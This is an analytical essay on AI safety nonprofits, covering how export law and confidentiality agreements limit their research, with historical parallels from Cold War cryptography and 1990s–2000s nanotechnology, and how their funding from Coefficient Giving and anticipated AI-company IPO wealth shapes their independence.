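Export law covers technical information as well as objects. An engineer who emails a missile design to Paris has exported it, and so has one who explains it to a French colleague in Ohio. The Commerce Department relied on this principle when it told Anthropic that the company's foreign employees needed a licence to use Fable 5. The rules could seriously harm AI safety nonprofits, since many employ people from several countries.

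But the rules generally exempt information that is already public and research that scientists intend to publish. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful AI models to its control list, but left out weights that the public could download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

This tolerance of open research goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s, when Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning military secrets from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1982 that a lot of technology had reached the Soviets, but that open science had contributed little. Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*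 (1985). Under the directive, "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Before awarding a grant, an agency should decide whether the project needs secrecy and, if so, classify it.

This arrangement is sensible because a scientist knows the conditions before starting work and can turn down the money. The Defense Department confirmed the policy in 2008, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But NSDD-189 is a presidential directive, so a president could cancel it without Congress. It also covers only federally funded research. A nonprofit funded by donations has to rely on the export exemptions and the Constitution instead.

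The directive also allows any restriction that a statute requires. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, warned that the directive left officials a loophole. In the late 1990s Congress moved all satellites by statute, including those that universities build for research, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the stricter rules for weapons. COGR, an association of research universities, complained about the change. Space scientists then had to worry about arms-trafficking law when they discussed their instruments with foreign students.

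Another weakness matters more to AI safety nonprofits. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) tells the university's staff that the exemption depends on sharing results broadly. A group that promises a company or an agency to keep its results confidential may therefore lose the exemption. It would then have to check whether the information is on a control list before showing it to foreign employees.

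In July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a plan to stop scientists from using its grants to work with foreign organisations that officials consider a security risk, including many Chinese companies, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). Scientists could still publish what they find under this rule. In August the White House called for "novel security solutions" to protect American research, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

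### A warning to cryptographers

Cryptography is the study of codes that keep messages private. After the Second World War, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most American experts in the field. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. A year later, three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a practical system, and *Scientific American* told readers they could get the paper by sending MIT a stamped envelope. The NSA had good reason to worry, because foreign governments could read the same papers and make their own messages harder to break.

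In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the research on cryptography and was about to hold a conference at Cornell. Without mentioning his employer, he warned that publishing this research or presenting it to foreigners might break the arms-export rules, which treated codes as munitions. The NSA denied that it had asked him to write, and a Senate committee later agreed.

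The letter had no legal force, but it worked for a while. MIT stopped sending out the paper while its lawyers studied the rules. At Cornell, Hellman presented his students' work himself, because a Stanford lawyer had advised that the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Nobody was prosecuted. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers told the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas would be unconstitutional, but the advice was private, so researchers continued to worry.

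That spring the government issued a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Another order covered the Phasorphone, a device that disguised telephone conversations. Davida's university protested publicly, and officials withdrew his order within about two months. The Phasorphone's inventors also went to the press, and the NSA withdrew their order a few months later, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*.

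Hibbard was right that officials had forbidden cryptographers to publish in the 1970s, though the orders didn't last. Officials imposed them because codes had military value, not because of public alarm or an accident. Public attention helped to get the orders lifted.

### The voluntary review

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion, arguing in a rare public speech in January 1979 that unrestricted publication could harm national security. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought together a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers, including the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review.

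Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which would read them quickly and explain any objection as far as it could without revealing secrets. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a small committee, with some members chosen by the NSA and others by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish even if the committee advised against it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even a voluntary system would discourage research and that nobody had shown a need for it.

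Many researchers took part in the review, and the NSA objected to few of their papers. The system resembled the one Gregory Breit set up for fission research in 1940, but Breit's ran during a war that most physicists thought they might lose. Cryptographers in the 1980s had less reason to make sacrifices, and many of their colleagues worked outside the United States. In 1987, for example, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity. Its inventors worked in Israel and had already described it at conferences around the world. Officials soon withdrew the order.

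The system also depended on everyone who had a copy of a paper keeping it private. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell, wrote a paper on fast encryption methods he had designed for Xerox. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which sold a lot of equipment to the government, agreed. But a reviewer gave the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

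### Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need an arms-export licence. They later dropped this requirement for the paper but not for the program, so Bernstein could explain his method to foreigners in English but could not send it to them as code without a licence.

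He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled the next year that a program's source code, the version that people write and read, is a form of speech. She also found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials could delay or refuse a licence without having to defend the decision in court. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one.

But Bernstein never won a final victory. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before they could do so. The case ended in 2003, after officials said they didn't intend to enforce the remaining rules against work like his. A different appeals court had ruled in April 2000 that source code is speech.

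Until the late 1990s American companies could usually export only weak encryption, with keys 40 bits long. Such a key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student tried them on borrowed computers and found the right one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him far longer than the age of the universe. New rules in 2000 let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review. Programmers could put their source code online if they told the government where it was.

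### Why the cryptographers won

The courts made the old rules risky to defend, but they were only part of the reason the government gave in, since the most important ruling had no legal force by then. Companies put much more pressure on officials. By the late 1990s people were shopping and banking online, and American software firms couldn't sell secure products to foreigners. More than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to end most of the controls.

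Foreign competition also weakened the security argument. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign criminal or spy could buy one, so the rules mostly hurt American companies.

The NSA wanted to control cryptography because it was useful in war, and failed largely because cryptography was also useful in business. Shulman and Armstrong's argument about decisive weapons explains only why the NSA wanted control. Codes mattered a great deal to the military, but no country could use them to disarm its rivals. The NSA remained interested after this failure, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe its secret efforts to weaken commercial encryption.

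AI research may have fewer powerful defenders than encryption did. Software companies fought the encryption rules because they wanted to sell the technology, and customers trusted methods that outside experts had tested. The leading American AI developers mostly sell access to models whose details they already hide from competitors. They would fight a rule against selling models abroad, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but they have less reason to fight a rule against publishing training methods.

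The legal argument is also less certain for AI models. Judges protected source code partly because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, and nobody can read billions of model weights that way. Most AI safety nonprofits produce ordinary research papers, which have much stronger protection. As in cryptography, secrecy in one country achieves little if researchers elsewhere publish the same thing, which Chinese companies such as DeepSeek often do.

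### Secrecy at the Singularity Institute

The US government is not publicly known to have ordered any AI safety nonprofit to keep its research secret. Some of these nonprofits have kept their research secret by choice. Around 2010, supporters of the Singularity Institute argued online about whether it should let outsiders inspect an AI before switching it on. The best argument for inspection was that a single mistake could be fatal, and more experts would be more likely to find it. The best objection was that news of a nearly finished AI would attract spies, as well as officials who would interfere with something they didn't understand.

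One participant thought that if the Institute ever solved the technical problem, politics would be the most likely reason for it to fail, because governments that took the subject seriously would never agree on what the machine should do. Another concluded that secrecy was safer, although people were already discussing the Institute's plans on a public website. A third suggested supervising the Institute while it worked, so that the final inspection would be quicker.

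In 2018 the Institute, by then called MIRI, adopted a formal policy that its director, Nate Soares (2018), called "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication had a specific benefit for safety. Soares mainly worried that a better theory of how to make AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared this with how probability theory helped people invent machines that can recognise a cat in a photograph, even though the theory alone can't do so.

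Soares also thought secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's staff had noticed that they avoided certain ideas because they might later have to decide whether publishing them was dangerous. They reported thinking more freely when they met in private and agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few outsiders seemed to find the early work useful. Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get criticism from other scientists and persuade donors to support the work.

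His reasons did not include public alarm or fear of the government. Growing interest in AI safety made the policy easier to adopt, though, because other groups were now persuading the wider field to take the danger seriously and MIRI had more money.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the new research to make it the organisation's main effort. MIRI never published most of the work, so outsiders can't tell whether critics would have found the problems sooner. The theory may have been too hard. By 2024 MIRI was prioritising public communication and policy, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their book for general readers. MIRI became much more public as attention to AI grew, but partly because its private research had failed.

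### What evaluators promise not to say

An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or investigates its incidents. It often needs to use a model before the public can, and the developer usually asks it to sign a confidentiality agreement first. The agreement may bar the evaluator from mentioning the model before its release or describing how the model works. The developer may also get to read the evaluator's report in advance.

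METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR said that OpenAI had shared sensitive information and, in return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public report. It said it had not given any developer this right over the other reports on its website. METR was honest about the condition, but readers still can't know what METR would have written otherwise.

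Confidentiality caused more trouble at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and answers, but its contract stopped Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until OpenAI was ready to announce its o3 model in December. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. After they and others complained, one of Epoch's leaders admitted that Epoch should have insisted on being more open.

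Some secrecy in testing is reasonable. An evaluator who finds an easy way to make a chatbot explain how to grow anthrax shouldn't publish the method before the company has fixed the problem. Test questions also lose their value if developers can train a model on the answers. But a company could also use a confidentiality agreement to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

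The Constitution doesn't protect evaluators from promises they make to companies. A court would be very sceptical of a government order barring METR from publishing a report, but it would probably enforce METR's promise to a company not to publish it. Private contracts may therefore restrict evaluators more than secrecy law does.

### Work that needs a clearance

The born-secret rule makes it hard to test what AI models know about nuclear weapons. An evaluator without a clearance can't see the correct answers, and a chatbot that gives one might have produced a government secret. Anthropic therefore let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, test Claude in a classified setting in 2024. An independent nonprofit couldn't have done the same tests without government help.

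Export law has affected some public tests too. The Center for AI Safety helped create a set of more than 3,000 questions that measure a model's knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Before Li and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), they removed sensitive material and checked that the remaining questions complied with the export rules. The published questions therefore cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind but not dangerous in itself.

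A few nonprofits do both secret and public research. RAND, which has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, does classified studies for the government and also publishes research on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 the British government's new AI taskforce recruited several smaller groups as partners, including the Center for AI Safety and METR's predecessor. Nonprofits rarely publish how many of their staff hold security clearances, so it is hard to know how common secret work has become.

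A clearance gives the government far more power over a researcher. People who get access to the most sensitive secrets usually have to submit related writing for official review, often for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government didn't claim that the book contained any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from the book. If a nonprofit's best researchers accept clearances, it may learn more about the danger but be able to tell the public less.

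### More secretive or more open?

Public attention could make AI safety nonprofits more secretive. More readers may mean more people who want to misuse their work, so a test of biological knowledge that only a few specialists noticed in 2019 might be unwise to publish in full today. Political attacks can also make staff careful about what they put in writing, since an investigator or a hostile journalist may read it later.

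Public attention also makes it harder for research groups to stay silent. Epoch explained its contract in detail only after people complained, and a group that asks Congress to restrict an industry can expect questions about its own evidence and its agreements with companies. Campaigning groups work mainly through publicity, but evaluators have less freedom to be open because a developer can refuse them access to its next model.

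MIRI, METR and Epoch are too few cases to show which effect is stronger, and each had reasons that had little to do with the public. The sample is also biased towards openness, because a group that quietly drops a paper after a lawyer's warning leaves no record. This may be the most common way that research stays secret. Someone could measure it by asking evaluators to say, without naming the companies, how many reports they had delayed, changed or abandoned at a developer's or government's request.

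## How does attention change who pays for AI safety nonprofits?

AI safety nonprofits need money as well as access to developers' models, and donors can influence their work without a confidentiality agreement. When public attention to a technology grows, new donors appear. Their money may make the nonprofits that first raised the subject much richer, or it may go elsewhere.

A small group of enthusiasts promoted nanotechnology and warned about it for over a decade before the US government began to spend heavily on it, but they received almost none of the money.

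### The Foresight Institute

Nanotechnology now usually means making and using structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres thick. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made the word famous with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), used it more narrowly. He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would put molecules together in chosen positions and could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He expected very cheap goods and machines that could repair human cells. But he warned that a hostile state could use assemblers to make weapons very quickly, and that badly designed ones might copy themselves until they had consumed every living thing.

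In 1986 Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that aimed to prepare society for assemblers. It relied on donations and membership fees, and from 1989 it held conferences that attracted academic chemists and physicists as well as enthusiasts. In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray calls people like Drexler "visioneers" because they combined a grand vision of the future with engineering work and a talent for publicity. In 1992 Drexler published detailed calculations and explained his ideas to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore.

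The Singularity Institute started in much the same way, with a founder from outside the universities and a similar mixture of promise and warning.

### The government's version of nanotechnology

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Federal spending on the field rose from about $270 million that year to $464 million the next. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, had spent years persuading agencies to support the idea, mostly by arguing that it would create new industries and that other countries were investing too. No accident had happened and few voters were asking for action, so economic value best explains the decision. Still, Drexler had helped create the excitement that made it easy to win support for the programme.

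The Initiative defined nanotechnology mainly by size, so a chemist who made stain-resistant coatings from particles 50 nanometres wide could now apply for nanotechnology grants, as could many people in electronics and materials science. Hardly any of the money went to research on assemblers.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that self-copying machines, engineered germs and intelligent robots could destroy humanity, and that scientists should give up the most dangerous research. Joy had learned about assemblers from Drexler's book, and he was much harder to dismiss than a small nonprofit. Scientists who wanted federal money for nanotechnology now had a good reason to keep their distance from Drexler, because a frightened Congress might cut the budget.

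The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had lobbied for the Initiative, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, and because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to release some of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them combine, and the parts of a living cell that build proteins already do something similar. Smalley answered that living cells need water for this chemistry, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make.

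*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the last of these letters on 1 December 2003. Smalley told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children". Two days later President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible. The final Act replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up by themselves. Chemists already knew this was possible. The Act also required officials to consider ethical concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". Congress had mentioned superhuman AI in a law seven months after Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about regulating it, but the clause gave officials no power to restrict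 anyone.

The Act also funded research on nanotechnology's effects on society, and the National Science Foundation set up university centres to do it. McCray worked at one of them. Even the study of nanotechnology's risks had passed from a nonprofit to professors with federal grants. The government never told the Foresight Institute to stop its work, but the Institute lost most of its influence over what "nanotechnology" meant.

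### Was Drexler simply wrong?

A simpler explanation is that Drexler's technical claims failed. By 2026 nobody had built an assembler, and a government that pays for science ought to favour things that work, such as coatings and smaller transistors.

Private money gave assemblers some chance to succeed without the government. The software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded Zyvex in 1997 to build an assembler, but the company ended up selling laboratory instruments and strengthened materials. This outcome is better evidence against Drexler than the argument about fingers, which mostly concerned a design he hadn't proposed.

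The evidence on whether assemblers can work is still incomplete, and one company's failure in a few years doesn't settle the question. In 2006 the National Research Council reviewed Drexler's approach, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such machines would perform, and recommended experiments. So the government turned away from assemblers before anyone knew whether they could work, and the lack of funding then made it harder to find out.

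Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the Singularity Institute, studied Drexler's movement for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He suggests that its advocates may have damaged their field by seeking publicity before they had much support from scientists. The timing fits, since Drexler wrote a popular book six years before his technical one. But if the idea was technically wrong, it would have struggled to win scientists over anyway, so the history doesn't show whether seeking publicity early caused the damage.

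The simpler explanation applies less to AI safety nonprofits, because there is now plenty of evidence for their early claims that AI would become very capable and sometimes behave in unwanted ways. Superintelligence remains a forecast. But a large funder could still redefine their subject and pay different people to study it, as happened to Drexler.

### From small donors to Coefficient Giving

*AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces AI safety philanthropy to the early 2000s, when the Singularity Institute depended on small gifts and a few wealthy supporters rather than rich foundations. These supporters included the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins and, from 2006, the investor Peter Thiel.

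When one supporter later proposed lobbying for large government grants, another doubted that the Institute could manage more than about twice its existing budget and warned that public money came with onerous requirements to disclose its work. Both problems came up again once governments and large foundations became interested.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Institute. He doubted its arguments and competence, and advised people not to donate to it. He then helped build Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and was funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky gradually changed his mind about the danger of AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Institute, by then called MIRI, $500,000, and larger grants followed.

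Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. But the field remained tiny. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on keeping AI systems under control and faithful to human intentions. Another $10 million, approved 12 days after Coefficient first talked to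 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, will help him set up an institute.

Public attention doesn't explain the timing of this growth very well. Coefficient doubled its commitments in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in, and made its August grants before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coefficient says it gave more because AI was improving faster than expected and because it wanted organisations to be ready to spend a lot of new philanthropic money that might soon arrive. It gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Eight months later, OpenAI asked Redwood to investigate the break-in.

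The accident may have helped Redwood. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years, and Coefficient mentions the investigation in its description of the grant. But Redwood also had a record of well-known research, and one example can't show how much the publicity mattered.

Funding also produces public attention, which makes it harder to tell whether attention changes funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for about ten years donors mostly paid nonprofits to persuade elite institutions, and describes a more recent effort to reach ordinary people. ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that got 1.8 million views. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI.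 If worried readers then donate, the nonprofits will have partly paid for the attention that brought in the donations.

### How much has the field received?

In 2025 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology researcher and critic of the field, traced more than $1 billion of its funding to a small circle of donors, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI had been manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion came from Coefficient.

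These figures imply that Coefficient supplied about 71% of the money and everyone else about $845 million. Coefficient reports $519 million for 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about $1.5 billion of its share for all the years up to 2023 and roughly the first nine months of 2026. That is plausible, since Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

This is only a rough check, because Coefficient's figures cover technical safety, security and building up the field. A critic might reasonably also count grants for AI policy, or for effective altruist groups that work partly on AI, and either would raise the total without any new donations.

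The difference between Weiss-Blatt's two totals, almost $1.9 billion, is also a poor measure of growth. It is far more than Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. The earlier total was only a minimum, and a wider definition or newly found grants could explain much of the difference.

A single gift could make up most of the $845 million from others. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and one of the donors Weiss-Blatt had named, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the Institute valued at about $665 million in its accounts. The Institute also campaigns about nuclear weapons, and a nonprofit can keep a gift like this for many years, so some of the money may not have been spent on AI safety.

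Many grants are also multi-year commitments. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years. Counting the full amount in 2026 would make that year's funding look larger, even though the grant averages only about $23 million a year.

Money that passes through several organizations can also be counted more than once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million for AI that year. Someone who adds FAR.AI's income to these funders' grants will count the same money twice. The Center, a think tank at Georgetown University, started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, so part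 of the money could be counted three times. The safest method is to count only the original donor's payment.

The full $2.879 billion, collected over many years, is less than half of 1% of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to all causes in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But a few hundred organisations share most of it, and they rely heavily on one foundation, Coefficient. A change of mind there would affect AI safety far more than any single donor could affect cancer research.

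### The $40 billion projection

Smith reports a much larger figure from 2026. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, spoke of about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both completed an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public. That annual amount is about 14 times Weiss-Blatt's total for past AI safety funding, but it refers to philanthropy in general, not specifically to AI safety.

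That would be a serious mistake, since the $40 billion is for every charitable cause, including malaria, universities and farm animals. Berger was also describing somebody else's model. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, had made the estimate in May with what she called napkin math:

| Expected donor | Calculation | Money for charity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
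| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their 13% of a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | A cautious guess, based on the company's scheme for matching gifts | $60 billion |
| Total | | $370 billion |

Ransohoff then assumed that these donors would spend 10% of the money each year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, they would spend over $100 billion a year.

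It could also be much lower. If the donors spent only 5% a year, the legal minimum for American private foundations, it would be $18.5 billion, or about $9 billion if the companies also lost half their value. The founders' pledges also aren't legally binding. Berger himself warned in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single estimate suggests.

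Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out in the same discussion that rich people gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier booms. His comparison seems too harsh, because his figure appears to be a share of their whole wealth, while Ransohoff counts only money already promised to charity. Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for distributing the money. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answered that an average hides the donors who never pay out anything, and the fund managers don't publish figures for each account.

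Nobody knows what share of the new money would go to AI safety. Coefficient expected to give about half of its own money to it in 2026, but Berger thinks most of the new donors won't follow Coefficient's advice. The OpenAI Foundation, which has more than half of the projected assets, also wants to fund research on diseases. Even 5% of $37 billion would be almost $2 billion a year for AI safety, nearly twice what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026.

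The first IPO, Anthropic's, began on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Existing shareholders usually have to wait some months after an IPO to sell their shares, so the cash will probably not reach nonprofits in large amounts until 2027.

### Public money and its conditions

Governments have spent far less on independent AI safety research than private donors have. The British government gave its AI taskforce £100 million in 2023 and later turned it into the AI Security Institute. Most of that money pays for the government's own staff and tests. In 2025 the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers outside researchers up to £1 million each and free computing from Amazon, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is about eight times as large as that fund. Resolution's leader,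 Geoffrey Irving, was previously the Institute's chief scientist, so the government also lost one of its most senior researchers to a privately funded group.

Some AI safety funding combines public and private money. Anthropic was one of the Alignment Project's partners from the start, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million of AI safety grants in October 2023, and Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants in early 2026 to fill gaps in AI model testing. It argues that the American, British and European testing bodies need outside experts even to perform their basic duties.

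Unlike in nanotechnology, the government hasn't displaced AI safety nonprofits, and it partly depends on their donors. Berger expects the people whom philanthropists fund today to later work for the regulators. That would make the regulators more competent, but it would also give a few donors a lot of influence over what regulators treat as dangerous.

In December 2023, six leaders of the House science committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. NIST was setting up an AI safety institute and planned to work with RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The committee leaders complained that NIST seemed to be choosing outside researchers without an open competition. They also thought much AI safety research was poor, because its authors mostly cited each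 other and often hadn't faced criticism from other experts.

The complaint about procedure was fair, because an agency that spends public money should let people compete for it, especially when a private donor has already chosen one of the candidates. The complaint about quality was fair for some of the work but less so for the rest, since machine-learning conferences had been reviewing papers on AI safety for years. The letter showed that nonprofits seeking public money will have to satisfy people outside their own circle, whereas a private foundation can trust the nonprofits' judgement.

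Public funders can also redefine the subject, as they did in nanotechnology. In February 2025 the British institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would focus on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. A month later, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members of its AI safety consortium a new agreement that omitted "AI safety" and "AI fairness", and had asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

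These changes hurt some researchers more than others. A nonprofit that tests whether models can help make biological weapons still fits the new priorities, but one that studies whether a model treats job applicants fairly doesn't. The Trump administration also seems very unlikely to fund a nonprofit that recommends a long pause in AI development.

For now, large AI safety nonprofits can refuse such conditions because Coefficient and other donors will pay instead. University researchers often have less choice. The nonprofits' position is very different from Drexler's. When the government ignored assemblers, no foundation was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on them.

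### Donors with shares in AI companies

Private money also comes with conditions, even when they are unwritten. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of the value of AI companies, so its funding will rise and fall with their share prices.

This describes the future better than the past. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. About four-fifths of the total therefore came from a fortune that began with Facebook, not from the companies that AI safety nonprofits investigate.

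But the field's older donors have connections to Anthropic too. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz has since moved his shares into a nonprofit, so any gains can increase his giving but not his personal wealth. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

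These connections create a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. If a nonprofit persuaded Congress to pass a law that delayed new AI models and halved Anthropic's value, the money that Anthropic's founders and staff plan to give away would fall from $150 billion to $75 billion, by Ransohoff's figures. A nonprofit director who hopes for some of that money has a reason to prefer milder rules, or at least to avoid the subject.

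A conflict of interest can also favour one company over another. When Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents, its main funder was linked to OpenAI's biggest rival by money and friendships. There is no evidence that these links changed Redwood's findings, and METR, whose policy is not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, investigated the same incident. But OpenAI's supporters could easily use the links to dismiss an unwelcome report. They would find it harder to dismiss a better-funded investigator without such links.

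Anthropic's shareholders may also be unusually willing to lose money. Many joined the company because they were worried about AI, and some want stricter regulation than it has accepted. Mowshowitz notes that Coxon pledged to donate his shares. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation shows that an AI company may pay to promote some regulation, but not that it would pay for a campaign to close its own laboratories.

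Another danger is that the money arrives too quickly. In *The Flood*, Leicht observes that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, which mostly use the same tactics. If newly rich employees all give to these groups, he expects opponents to organise against them and politicians to avoid the issue. He would rather donors funded a wider range of organisations, including ones that can talk to both parties. This seems sensible, but someone has to found those organisations first, and few people know both AI and Congress well.

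The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed what happens when one volatile company supports a field. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised enormous sums to effective altruist causes, and his foundation had given away more than $100 million in under a year. Nonprofits suddenly lost grants they had hired people to carry out. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers then tried to recover some of the money already paid, including $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety. An ordinary fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't lead to demands for repayment, but it could leave many nonprofits short of money at the same time.

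Reich's objection to large donors would apply even if AI companies never lost any value. He argues that philanthropy deserves scrutiny because it uses private wealth, subsidized by tax breaks, to influence public life. He thinks donors should pay for experiments and then ask voters and legislators to adopt the ones that work. Berger answers that people should be free to give according to their own idea of a good world, and that charity can help people whom markets and elections neglect, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine.

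Berger's answer is strongest for vaccines, because the children can benefit without anyone else having to obey a new rule. It is weaker for AI policy, where a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions is trying to change what everyone else is allowed to do, so the public has more reason to ask who paid for the campaign.

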